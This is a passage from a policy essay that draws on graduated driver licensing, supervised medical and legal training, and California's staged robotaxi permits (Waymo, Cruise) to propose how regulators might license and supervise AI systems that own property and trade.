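On these figures, the increases at 18 and 19 cancel nearly three quarters of the gain at 16 and 17. For all four ages together, Masten, Foss and Marshall estimated a 3 percent reduction, with a range from an 8 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. Masten's dissertation is slightly more encouraging. It estimates that all special licensing rules for teenagers together led to a net 544 fewer drivers in fatal crashes over twelve years.

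One explanation for the increase is that restricted drivers get less practice. An 18-year-old who has never driven friends home at midnight may be doing it for the first time without an experienced driver beside her. Another is that teenagers wait until 18 to get a licence. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2014) points out that every American scheme except New Jersey's covered only new drivers under 18. Justin McNaull of the American Automobile Association told the public radio station KBIA that older teenagers were avoiding the complicated process, since at 18 they could often get a licence within weeks.

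Waiting would put more complete novices on the road at 18, and some evidence suggests that they crash more often. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* followed new drivers in Ohio, where anyone licensed before 18 must complete both the graduated stages and driver training. Those licensed at 18 had the highest crash rates in the first two months and the first year. They may differ in other ways, such as family income, and the researchers had no data on how far each group drove.

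If teenagers lack practice, the licensing authority should let them make the risky trips under supervision before it lifts the ban. If they are instead waiting for the limits to expire, the authority should apply the limits to every new driver regardless of age. *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018) notes that Australian schemes typically cover applicants up to 25. An AI holder could wait far more patiently than a 16-year-old, so its limits should depend on what it has done, not on how long it has existed.

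Economists have argued that the laws may save lives mainly by keeping teenagers from driving. According to Moore and Morris, Gilpin (2019), in *Teen driver licensure provisions, licensing, and vehicular fatalities*, attributes the reductions in deaths mostly to fewer licences. A conference paper, *Graduated Driver Licensing Laws, Teen Licensure, and Vehicular Fatalities*, reports that raising the age for driving alone to at least 16 and a half cut deaths by 14 percent and licences by 34.9 percent. Night restrictions cut licences by 9.4 percent but had no effect on deaths. All the effects became negligible after the age of 17.

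If licences fell by 35 percent and deaths by only 14 percent, deaths per licence rose by about a third. The remaining drivers had not necessarily become worse, since the teenagers who put off getting a licence may have been the careful ones, or the ones who would have driven least. But it is hard to find any sign of improved driving in those figures.

The best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from New South Wales. In July 2007 the state banned first-year drivers from carrying two or more passengers under 21 between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. Drivers who broke the ban got a fine, now A$581, and three penalty points, one short of suspension. Moore and Morris used the licence records of everyone born since 1980, linked to police crash reports. They compared the change in night crashes with several passengers to the change in similar daytime crashes, which the ban did not cover. The state also introduced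 longer learner periods and a phone ban that month, but those applied at all hours and should have affected both kinds of crash.

Night crashes with several passengers fell by 57 percent, and the hospitalisations and deaths they caused fell by 58 percent. Crashes with one passenger or none did not rise, so groups of friends had not just split up into more cars. Crashes with several passengers between 8 and 11 p.m. fell by 15 percent, perhaps because there is less point in driving friends to a party if you can't drive them back. Only about a quarter of the casualties avoided were the drivers, and the rest were passengers and other people on the road.

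The effect continued after the ban ended. The drivers had 44 percent fewer crashes of this kind in their second year and 24 percent fewer in their third than earlier drivers who had never faced the restriction. The 15 percent difference in the fourth year could be due to chance. Moore and Morris (2024) reached the same conclusion in the version they published in an economics journal.

The drivers had changed their habits but had probably not become more skilful. Collisions in which the new driver is not at fault depend mostly on how much she drives. Moore and Morris found that these fell by 71 percent during the restricted year, about as much as all collisions with another vehicle. So the drivers were making fewer late-night trips with friends, which alone can account for the whole improvement. The effect was weaker among drivers who already had a licence when the ban began, as one would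 expect if habits form in the first months of driving, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance by the usual test.

This contradicts the American research less than it seems to, because in both countries the gains come from trips that teenagers don't make. American laws kept some teenagers from driving at all, and they made up for it later, while the Australian ban covered only trips they turned out not to miss much. They could still learn to drive on other trips, and Moore and Morris found no sign that the ban delayed their skills.

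Researchers still don't know whether teaching would do better. *Variation in Young Driver Training Requirements by State* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2024) attributes 75 percent of young novices' crashes to driver error, particularly failures to notice and respond to hazards. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a trial in Pennsylvania that will randomly assign 999 learners to professional lessons, online hazard training or an unrelated course. The trial will then compare the groups' crashes.

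An AI holder probably would not form habits in the same way. A model whose weights stay fixed while it trades may not keep avoiding a type of deal once the ban ends. If its developer trains the next version on its record, the restricted stage could influence later behaviour, but a regulator could not assume that this would happen.

### Northern Ireland's new scheme

The most recent scheme took effect in Northern Ireland on 1 October 2026. The Assembly approved the regulations on 23 June, as 4ni's *Assembly Approves Graduated Driver Licensing For October Rollout* (2026) reports. Drivers aged 17 to 23 hold 8 percent of the licences there but were involved in 24 percent of fatal or serious collisions in 2024.

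New learners in Northern Ireland must now spend at least six months learning and complete 14 training modules in a logbook, which an instructor or supervising driver signs. After the test they display an "R" plate for two years instead of one. For the first six months, drivers under 24 also face a limit on passengers aged 14 to 20 between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. FleetPoint's *Northern Ireland to introduce UK's first graduated driving licence* and Auto Express' *Graduated driving licences to boost young driver safety in Northern Ireland* say the limit is one passenger, but Auto Express' launch-day report, *Graduated driving licence scheme launched in the UK* (2026), says none are allowed. Immediate family are exempt. A breach can bring three penalty points, and new drivers who collect six within two years lose their licence.

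The restrictions will take effect gradually. According to LBC's *What are the driving licence restrictions coming into force this week?* (2026), anyone who already had a provisional licence can take the test under the old rules until the end of March 2027. A learner who starts now cannot take it before April. Any effect on crashes would therefore not be visible until well into 2027, and in so small a place it may take several years to distinguish from chance.

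Northern Ireland also abolished its 45 mph limit for learners and new drivers, so a restriction on a few dangerous trips has replaced one on all their driving. Great Britain has not introduced graduated licences. A transport minister said in 2025 that the government was not considering them, and it has since concentrated on a possible six-month minimum learning period.

### Limiting risk or limiting size

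Suppose 2 percent of an AI holder's contracts are for work such as running hospital software, and each of these does 30 times as much expected harm as an ordinary contract. By the formula above, they account for 38 percent of the total expected harm. A regulator who banned them would remove that harm and still see how the AI performed on the other 98 percent of its contracts. A size cap that halved the AI's business would remove more of the harm, 50 percent, but would also halve the evidence about how the AI performs.

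Restricting risky situations works only if the authority knows which situations are risky. Road authorities do, because the American government has recorded every fatal crash for decades, including who was in the car and the time. Nobody has such a record for AI systems that own property, so any first list of risky contracts would be partly guesswork. Driving limits are also easier to enforce, because the police can check a clock and count passengers, whereas Monzo had to judge which customers were off limits. For the same reason, a rule against contracts worth more than $50,000 to one customer would be easier to enforce than a rule against dangerous contracts.

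Drivers also need no size limit because one person can drive only one car at a time. An AI holder has no such natural limit. It could avoid every forbidden situation, write millions of harmless greeting cards and become very rich. The list of forbidden situations would have to include some defined by size, such as controlling a large share of a market or buying enough computing power to train a stronger model.

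A ban also prevents the authority from learning how the entrant would behave in the forbidden situation. A year of faultless daytime driving shows little about how a teenager would drive late at night. California addresses this by requiring that ten of the fifty practice hours be at night, with an adult beside the driver. Similarly, an AI holder could take on its first hospital contracts with a human approving each change to the software, so that the regulator could see some of its work there before it worked alone.

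## Requiring a supervisor: provisional professional licences

A provisional licence lets trainee doctors and lawyers practise under supervision before they qualify fully. They may do dangerous work almost from the start, as long as a qualified person is responsible for it. Regulators stop trainees from acting alone, but they don't cap the value of a trainee lawyer's cases or ban trainee surgeons from difficult operations. Trainees therefore get practice in risky situations while someone who can step in is watching, whereas a night driving ban keeps new drivers out of such situations. Learner drivers also practise under supervision, but only for a few months, while doctors work under some supervision for years.

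### A British doctor's first year

A new medical graduate in Britain holds provisional registration with the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors. According to the GMC's *Purpose and limitations of provisional registration*, she may work only in an approved first-year post in the Foundation Programme, the two-year training that follows medical school. She may not take ordinary temporary jobs elsewhere, even at her own level, but she may do occasional extra shifts in her own programme's placements if she stays within her competence and her educational supervisor supports it.

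If she completes the year, her university or the body that runs her training signs a certificate of experience. The certificate lets her apply for full registration and start the second foundation year, according to the GMC's *First year of the Foundation Programme (F1)*. Senior doctors still supervise her after that, but the law no longer limits her to a training post.

She has 1,125 days (three years and 30 days) to get the certificate. The GMC's *Time limit on provisional registration* explains that most doctors need about 12 months. When the time runs out, the GMC takes her off the register and she cannot apply for provisional registration again. The GMC therefore asks anyone who needs longer to get in touch beforehand. Until April 2015, doctors could stay provisionally registered indefinitely. MDDUS's *Time limit on provisional registration comes into force* (2015) reports that the GMC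 expected the limit to reduce the risk of doctors working outside the scope of their registration.

A provisional doctor who does very little for three years loses her registration, whereas a new American bank's capital condition expires even if the bank does very little. Under a rule like the GMC's, an AI holder could not escape its limits by waiting.

### How closely the senior doctor watches

US states commonly give trainee doctors, called residents, a training licence that covers only work in their training programme. Residents can apply for a full licence after one to three years of training, depending on the state. The hospital decides how much a resident may do alone on a given day, under rules from the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits the programmes.

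ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) define three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the senior doctor is in the room for the key parts of the patient's care, or follows it live through a video or similar link if the specialty allows it. Under indirect supervision, the senior doctor isn't watching but is immediately available to advise or come and help. Under oversight, the senior doctor reviews the work afterwards and gives feedback.

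First-year residents must start under direct supervision. The programme's director and teachers then use published criteria called the Milestones to decide how much authority each resident gets. Supervision also depends on the patient. A resident who treats routine cases with a supervisor down the corridor may have that supervisor beside her for a sicker patient, even if no one has found fault with her work.

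The ACGME also requires each resident to know what she may do without asking, and each programme to set guidelines on when she must contact a senior doctor. The doctors must tell patients what part each doctor plays in their care. Residents may work no more than 80 hours a week, averaged over four weeks. First-year residents may not take outside medical jobs, so their supervisors can see all the medicine they practise. An AI holder's supervisor would also need to be able to see all its activity, because a clean record in one account would mean little if the AI were trading through another.

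### Trusting a trainee one task at a time

The Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate proposed in 2005 that supervisors should decide which tasks they trust a trainee to do, and he called these tasks entrustable professional activities. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* distinguishes these activities, which are pieces of work, from competencies, which are qualities of a person. For example, discharging a patient from hospital is an activity, and communicating well is a competency.

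Supervisors most often rate trust on a scale of five levels. The table applies this scale to inserting a central line, a thin tube that carries drugs into a large vein, often in the neck. A badly placed needle can puncture a lung or an artery.

| Level | What the trainee does | Where the supervisor is | Closest ACGME level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watches | Inserts the line herself | None |
| 2 | Inserts the line | Stands beside her, guiding each step | Direct |
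| 3 | Inserts the line and calls if she has trouble | Close by, and comes when called | Indirect |
| 4 | Inserts the line and reports it | Reviews the notes and the X-ray afterwards | Oversight |
| 5 | Teaches a junior colleague to insert lines | Leaves the trainee to supervise | Senior resident supervising juniors |

A trainee can be at level 4 for inserting central lines and level 2 for draining fluid from the chest. An authority could likewise let an AI holder sign office leases alone, require a human to approve each loan it makes, and bar it from buying computing power until it has a record in leasing and lending. This would be more precise than a single limit on all its activity.

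On some rating forms, supervisors say how they would assign the task if they supervised the same trainee again in a similar situation. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation*, an occupational therapy study, uses such a form. The study also gives each activity a written description that includes its limits, the risks if the trainee fails, the evidence supervisors should use, and an expiry date. The expiry date matters because skills fade, and a regulator could use one to make an AI's permission lapse if it is never used.

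Hospitals apply the idea less systematically. According to *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, supervisors often decide what to entrust to trainees each day without spelling out the decision, and the needs of the service often guide them. A trainee may therefore regularly work alone because her supervisors trust her or because her hospital is short of staff.

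The levels expected of new doctors also differ from place to place. *The development of a framework of entrustable professional activities* describes nine activities for new doctors in Ireland, including admitting patients and prescribing drugs. The working group judged most of them suitable for level 4 or 5 in the intern year. *Bridging the gap* examines first-year doctors in an emergency department whose rules required supervision at all times, so level 4 was probably out of reach that year. It proposes splitting the lower part of the scale into finer steps. If several countries graded AI holders, they would have to agree on what each grade permitted before one country could rely on another's grades.

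### Supervised lawyers in Australia and California

Most new Australian lawyers have to work under supervision for a set period. According to the Victorian Legal Services Board's *Supervised Legal Practice* (2026), the period is 18 months for those who did their practical training mainly under a working lawyer, and two years for those who took a course instead. The Board counts only time spent practising, so part-time lawyers take longer to complete the period. Even then, the lawyer must apply to have the supervision condition removed.

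California tried supervised practice when the pandemic delayed its bar exam, the test that lawyers must pass to qualify. The first of two programmes opened in November 2020 and let that year's law graduates practise under a licensed lawyer until they passed the exam (State Bar of California, *Provisional Licensure Program Background*). When the state's Supreme Court extended the programme, 645 of its 912 participants (71 percent) were fully licensed (Daily Journal, *Provisional Licensure Program extended 3 more years*).

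The second programme, the Pathway, let some candidates skip retaking the exam. California had lowered its passing score in 2020 but did not apply the new score to earlier candidates. Those who had failed since 2015 with scores that would now pass could instead complete 300 hours of supervised work, about seven and a half weeks full-time, and get a positive evaluation from their supervisor. The Pathway closed at the end of 2025. The State Bar of California's *Admissions* reports that nearly 85 percent of its 1,021 participants became lawyers.

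According to the State Bar of California's *Provisionally Licensed Lawyers*, a provisional lawyer may do nearly everything a fully licensed lawyer may, but must tell people that her licence is provisional and report at once if her supervisor stops supervising her. *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* (Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman, 2024) analysed the State Bar's surveys of participants. Almost half the candidates had used all six skills that the State Bar considered essential, such as advising clients and litigating, and 85 percent had used at least four. But a few had used only one, and they could earn the same licence as the others.

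Supervised practice in these and some other American programmes ends in different ways:

| Programme | Supervised work | What ends the supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria | 18 months or two years | The lawyer completes the time and applies for release |
| California, 2020 graduates | Until the programme closes | The lawyer passes the bar exam |
| California, Pathway | 300 hours | The supervisor gives a positive evaluation |
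| District of Columbia, from 2020 | Three years | The time runs out |
| Oregon | A set number of hours | State examiners approve a portfolio of the lawyer's work |

In Oregon, someone other than the supervisor decides whether the candidate qualifies. The other licensing schemes in the table rely on a set length of time, an exam or the supervisor's sign-off.

### Doctors who trained abroad

American states have traditionally made experienced foreign doctors repeat a residency, which takes at least three years, before they can practise. In 2023 Tennessee passed a law that lets some of them work on a provisional licence instead. The doctor must have finished training abroad and have a job at a hospital group that trains residents. After two years in good standing, she can get a full licence. Other states have since passed their own versions. In Virginia, a doctor works for about two years on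 a provisional licence, then two in an underserved area, before she can get a full licence.

It is too early to judge the results, because Tennessee's law took effect in July 2024 and hardly anyone could have finished the two years before this summer. A licence doesn't guarantee a job. The doctor still needs a visa, an insurer and a hospital willing to supervise her, and many hospitals want certification from a specialty board, which usually requires an accredited residency.

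### Whether supervisors keep newcomers out

Critics of licensing argue that it protects the people who already have licences. Doctors and lawyers help write the entry rules, and they can charge more if fewer people get in. A supervision requirement can make this worse because the newcomer needs the consent of a particular member of the profession, who may be a future competitor.

A certificate that requires supervision is of little use to a lawyer whom nobody will supervise. According to Lawyers Weekly's *NSW lawyer claims to be stuck with useless practising certificate*, the New South Wales Law Society found in 2025 that a solicitor had practised unsupervised and without insurance. It decided not to punish him but made two years of supervised practice a condition of his certificate, and said that the law did not allow it to waive the condition.

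Californian candidates had less trouble finding a supervisor. Merritt and colleagues report that 71 percent had no difficulty and 7 percent had great difficulty. Those figures leave out people who never found one, but among eligible people who did not join the programme, only 7 percent gave that as a reason, while 84 percent had never heard of the programme. Supervisors did get some cheap labour, since 42 percent of Pathway candidates worked unpaid. Many of these candidates already had full-time jobs elsewhere and did their hours as part-time volunteers.

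Defenders of licensing reply that the entry test protects clients. Anderson and Muller (2019), in *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar*, found that Californian lawyers with lower exam scores were more likely to face discipline during their careers, and they expect a lower passing score to increase malpractice and misconduct. The link between scores and discipline is evidence that the exam measures something relevant, though many kinds of bad work never lead to discipline. Merritt and colleagues, who favour supervised routes, answer that a two-day written exam cannot test how a lawyer handles clients and gives an advantage to people who can afford eight to ten weeks of full-time study. Of those eligible for the Pathway in 2022, 43 percent of women of colour had taken part, compared with 32 percent of white men.

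Both arguments can be right. The best test would compare the later disciplinary records of Pathway lawyers with those of lawyers who only passed the exam, but neither work makes that comparison.

An AI holder would have a harder time finding a neutral supervisor. An accountant might refuse to supervise an AI that would take her clients, and the AI's developer would want it to succeed. A public office could supervise as a last resort and charge for its time, which would at least prevent a competitor from keeping the AI out.

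### What closer supervision achieves

Extra supervision may reduce mistakes only slightly if trainees already have some. In a randomised trial published in 2018, Massachusetts General Hospital had senior doctors join residents' morning rounds for patients already on the ward, in addition to seeing new patients with them. The added supervision did not reduce medical errors by more than chance could explain, and the most junior doctors spoke less when a senior doctor was there. Residents were supervised in both arms of the trial, so it doesn't show that trainees would be safe alone.

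The Californian evidence is weaker because it consists of supervisors' opinions, which don't show what happened to clients. In a State Bar survey, 61 percent of the supervisors who replied were very satisfied with their candidate's work and 30 percent were satisfied. They were also asked to what extent candidates made mistakes that newly licensed lawyers wouldn't have made, and their average answer was 0.5 on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (to a great extent). Only about a third of the supervisors replied, and all of them had volunteered to supervise.

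### What it costs in supervisors' time

Half the Californian supervisors reported that supervision cost their organisation nothing, and another quarter called the cost small. Having a candidate also let 87 percent of supervisors serve more clients. But one thought the year before licensing was "uneconomical", and another found that the candidate created more work than she saved. Some trainees left as soon as they had their licence, so the organisation lost the benefit of training them. Even so, 71 percent of supervisors would do it again and 13 percent would not.

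The programmes had 1,393 supervisors for 1,585 candidates, or nearly one each. This was practical because a new lawyer works at about the same speed as the person checking her, but it may not be practical for an AI holder. If an AI signs 10,000 contracts a month and a human takes five minutes to check each one, the checking takes 833 hours, or about five full-time employees. At $60 an hour, that adds $5 to each contract. An AI that arranges $2,000 repairs can easily pay this, but one that sells $3 greeting cards would have to stop.

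Reviewing only some contracts after the AI has signed them is cheaper. If 1 percent of the contracts are bad, a random check of 300 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If a single contract among the 10,000 is disastrous, the same check has only a 3 percent chance of finding it, and by then it is too late. Oversight therefore suits frequent small faults, but preventing rare disasters requires somebody to approve each contract beforehand. Similarly, a hospital supervisor reviews routine notes at the end of the day but stands beside a trainee who is inserting her first central line.

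Supervision assumes that the supervisor can recognise a mistake. A senior doctor usually can, because she has done the procedure many times. A human who supervises an AI's trading strategy may understand it less well than the AI does, in which case her approval would add little protection. The authority could respond by allowing only contracts that a person can check, even if that rules out some of the AI's most profitable ideas.

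### Who answers for a mistake

Supervisors and employers can be held responsible for a trainee's mistakes. In California, a supervising lawyer agrees to take professional responsibility for the candidate's work, and the State Bar can discipline both the lawyer and the candidate. According to the Law Society of New South Wales' *Practising in NSW Under the Uniform Law* (2018), every principal of a law firm must take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm's lawyers meet their obligations. In American teaching hospitals, a named senior doctor is ultimately responsible for each patient, although the ACGME holds that every doctor involved shares the responsibility. A patient who sues a trainee for negligence can usually also sue the hospital that employs the trainee, and the hospital or its insurer often pays.

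Inexperience alone doesn't excuse a trainee's mistakes. In the English case of Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority, a junior doctor put a tube into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so staff misread the baby's oxygen level and gave too much oxygen. He had asked a more senior doctor to check his work, but that doctor missed the error. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that trainees must meet the standard of the post they fill. It found that the junior doctor had met that standard by asking for help, and that the senior doctor was negligent. The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on whether the oxygen had caused the baby's blindness.

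That rule gives a trainee a good reason to call her supervisor when in doubt. It could work for an AI holder too, if the AI's own bond paid for harm from decisions it made alone and the supervisor's insurance paid for harm from decisions the supervisor wrongly approved. Supervisors would then have a reason to check decisions before approving them. The AI might also refer every decision to avoid liability, so the authority would have to limit referrals or charge for them.

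Insurers also influence how much a trainee may do. Merritt and colleagues quote a Californian supervisor whose insurer agreed not to raise the premium if he reviewed all the candidate's work and filed it under his own name. Another supervisor's policy didn't cover candidates at hearings, so his candidate did the work of a law clerk. The State Bar had given both candidates the same broad licence, but the insurers narrowed it. Insurers of AI holders would probably do the same, and they might price the risk of particular contracts better than a legislature could.

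A supervisor can overrule a trainee, as when a senior doctor stops a junior from operating, but has no claim on the trainee's salary. The human veto in Brensing's proposal, by contrast, puts the AI's earnings at risk. If the supervisor could veto only particular contracts, the veto would not affect the AI's savings, and the AI would have more reason to keep the peace.

### Why supervisors pass weak trainees

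Supervisors find it hard to fail trainees, a problem medical educators call "failure to fail". A supervisor who fails a trainee has to document the reasons, may face an appeal and may have to keep working with her for months, while one who passes her can leave the problem to the next hospital. Many supervisors also like their trainees, need their labour or doubt their own judgement after a short placement. The ACGME tries to reduce this doubt by requiring placements long enough for teachers to assess each resident.

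California's Pathway made leniency easy because the person who wrote the evaluation was often the candidate's employer. By autumn 2022, 83.5 percent of participants had qualified, 10.5 percent were still working towards it and 6 percent had been suspended or had left. Some of that 6 percent had withdrawn or lost their supervisor, so supervisors rejected an even smaller share for poor work. The evaluation therefore screened out very few people, though this doesn't prove that supervisors were lenient, because every participant had an exam mark that would pass today.

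Suppose that 10 percent of candidates are too weak to practise, and that supervisors pass 98 percent of the good ones and 85 percent of the weak ones. Then 8.8 percent of those who pass are weak, so the evaluation has barely lowered their share. If supervisors passed only half of the weak candidates, the share would fall to 5.4 percent.

Some programmes make it harder for supervisors to pass trainees carelessly. The form in *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* asks supervisors whether they directly observed the student and feel able to judge her, and it lets them answer that they can't evaluate a task. The ACGME tracks how many of a programme's graduates have earned specialty certification seven years after they finish. This can expose a programme that passes everyone, but only after its weak graduates have been treating patients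 for years.

Oregon's separate examiners are a faster check. They review a sample of the candidate's work, including material on advising clients and negotiating, and gain nothing from passing her. An AI holder's regulator could easily copy this, because the AI's contracts and messages already exist as records. The examiners should choose the sample themselves, since a developer who wanted the AI promoted would send its best work.

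## Staged permits already given to AI systems

California has loosened its limits on driverless taxis in steps, and Utah plans to do the same with software that renews prescriptions. Researchers have proposed similar stages for AI agents that carry out computer tasks for a user. In all these cases a company or its customer, rather than the AI system, holds the permission, keeps the money and pays for mistakes. These schemes are still closer to a licensing regime for AI than bank charters or learner's permits are, because the authority has to judge software that its maker can change overnight.

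### Two agencies and three stages

A company needs permission from two state agencies to run driverless taxis in California, as the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the Commission decides whether the company may charge for rides and whether its passenger safety plan is adequate.

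A company that applies to the DMV has to define where and in what conditions its cars can drive (the operational design domain). The DMV grants the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of death or injury within that domain. The company must apply again before it adds a new area. Its plan for the Commission covers matters such as how a blind rider finds the right car and how quickly someone answers a rider who calls for help. The commissioners decide on a company's first application, and their staff can approve later expansions that fit the existing rules.

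Under the rules in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to run a commercial service. It must drive 50,000 miles in each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicles and the company's operations are safe.

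Because the DMV counts miles, a company cannot complete a stage just by waiting, as a new American bank can. But 50,000 miles is only about what four American drivers cover in a year. That is enough to show whether the cars can handle ordinary traffic, but far too little to estimate how often they would kill someone.

Few companies reach the last stage. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, down from a high of 58, and six have received permits to test without one. The analysis lists Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, as the only one with a permit for commercial service.

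### How Waymo's area grew

The Commission's letter dates each expansion of Waymo's paid driverless service:

| DMV approval | Commission approval | Days between | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|
| By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | At least 241 | San Francisco and part of San Mateo County |
| 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 50 | Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula |
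| 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 63 | More of the Peninsula, and San José |
| 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 | 266 | More of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento |

The latest approval covers 18 counties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions* (2026). The approval took longer partly because of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, which left more than 60 Waymo cars stuck in traffic. In May the Commission's staff asked how the company would protect riders in such an emergency and how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars.

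San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, that Waymo would take business from taxis, and that cities had no say. The staff rejected the protest because objectors may challenge whether an application meets the rules, but not the rules themselves. They added that road safety was the DMV's responsibility. Limiting protests this way stops taxi companies from blocking a competitor at every step. It also means that people who expect to bear the risk have to raise it when the state writes its rules, possibly years before a car arrives in their town.

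Infobae's *El vacío regulatorio que te permite viajar gratis en Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo began carrying passengers in its new vehicle, the Ojai, in June, but had to offer the rides for free until the Commission approved the vehicle. Waymo still charged for rides in its older Jaguars. A ban on charging indirectly caps size, because each free ride costs the company money and it has little reason to offer more than it needs for testing. The ban is also easy to enforce. An authority could let an AI holder enter a new line of work on the same terms, provided the unpaid stage was short. During a long one, the AI would gain nothing from trade, and an AI without a rich parent company could not afford to continue.

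Waymo's permit now covers a much larger area than its cars serve. KPBS's *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch in San Diego* (2026) reports that the company planned to start there with about 40 square miles and a couple of dozen vehicles. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, said in Mass Transit's *Waymo announces huge expansion across Bay Area, but when will it start?* that the pace would depend on performance, not time. Waymo can afford to expand slowly, and it stands to lose a large business if it has a bad crash. A small AI permit holder with little to lose might use all of its permission on the first day.

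### Cruise loses its driverless permits

In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., with about 30 cars driving at no more than 30 miles an hour. Fourteen months later, in August 2023, it let both Cruise and Waymo operate throughout the city at all hours.

Just over a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck. Transport Topics' *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes* reports that the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and that Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. The night fleet had therefore grown to roughly 300 cars, about ten times its starting size, in 14 months. The DMV wanted the cut to last until it had finished investigating and Cruise had taken "appropriate corrective actions", according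 to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*.

Halving a fleet halves the expected number of crashes, but each remaining car is as dangerous as before. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), an unknown driver struck a pedestrian in central San Francisco on 2 October 2023, and she fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

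The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing on 24 October. CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis* reports that the DMV found the cars were not safe for the public. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information and said the company had at first shown officials only the video from before the dragging. Cruise denied this.

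The dispute over the video shows how much the DMV depended on the company for information. Any authority that sets staged limits has the same problem if the entrant controls the records. California's 2026 rules require more data from companies, including reports of system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. For an AI holder, the authority could ask banks and customers to send it transaction records directly, so that the AI and its developer could not choose which records it sees.

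The suspension put Cruise back at the first stage, with a permit to test only with a safety driver. But the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave the suspension "no set time", and Cruise never ran driverless taxis in California again. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The lack of a deadline was also a burden for Wells Fargo, but unlike Cruise, it had profits from an existing business to support it while it waited.

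### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo began driving passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. It stopped these rides in May 2026 after some of its cars drove into construction sites, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Waymo's federal recall report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

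On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered another closed work zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban ends when Waymo shows that it has fixed the faults. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets but continued to serve ordinary streets.

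This was a much narrower step-down than Cruise's. The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions when safety requires it, and the freeway ban restricts location. Like a night driving rule for teenagers, it bans driving in a dangerous situation and allows the rest. A regulator that can only suspend a permit may hesitate to act on a moderate fault because the penalty is so severe.

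The DMV acted although nobody had been hurt in the November incidents and Waymo's overall record looks good. Waymo's cars have driven more than 220 million miles without a driver, and the company says they have 94 percent fewer serious-injury collisions than human drivers. That figure is an average over mostly ordinary driving, so it is weak evidence of how the cars handle a rare situation such as a closed lane full of workers. Similarly, an AI holder with a million satisfied customers could regularly get one type of contract wrong.

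Because Waymo had stopped voluntarily, it apparently decided for itself in July that its repairs were good enough, but they were not. An authority that wants entrants to admit faults should welcome voluntary pauses, but it could still require its own test before the entrant resumes. For a fault like this one, the test might be a few hundred simulated and staged work zones that the company had not seen before.

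The total amount of harm can rise even as an entrant's record improves. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year because there were more cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), even though the crash rate per mile is falling. A regulator needs to consider both figures, because looking only at the rate would lead it to keep raising the limit, and looking only at the total would lead it never to raise it. The rate is the better guide to whether the software is improving, but the total matters more for anything that could overwhelm the people who have to clean up, such as sixty cars stalling at once.

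### The federal limit of 2,500 cars

American safety standards were written for cars with human drivers, so a car without a steering wheel or pedals generally needs a federal exemption. The usual kind covers at most 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12 months. NHTSA granted one to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, which started paid rides in Las Vegas in August 2026.

In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the limit from 2,500 vehicles to 25,000 in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 in each of the next two. The Senate never voted on it. The largest proportional increase, tenfold, would have come in the first year, when regulators would have known least. Doubling the limit each year instead would have reached 40,000 in the fourth year and given NHTSA three chances to stop the increases.

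A limit on cars sold per year also allows the total to keep growing. A manufacturer that renewed its exemption and sold 2,500 cars every year would have 10,000 on the road after four years. The limit doesn't apply to Waymo, the largest operator, because its vehicles have steering wheels and pedals. Congress capped cars with unusual designs, but the risk now comes mostly from automated driving systems in ordinary cars. Lawmakers writing a cap for AI holders would also need to define its scope carefully, since a limit on companies run by AI would miss an AI that ran its business through a company with a human director.

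### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

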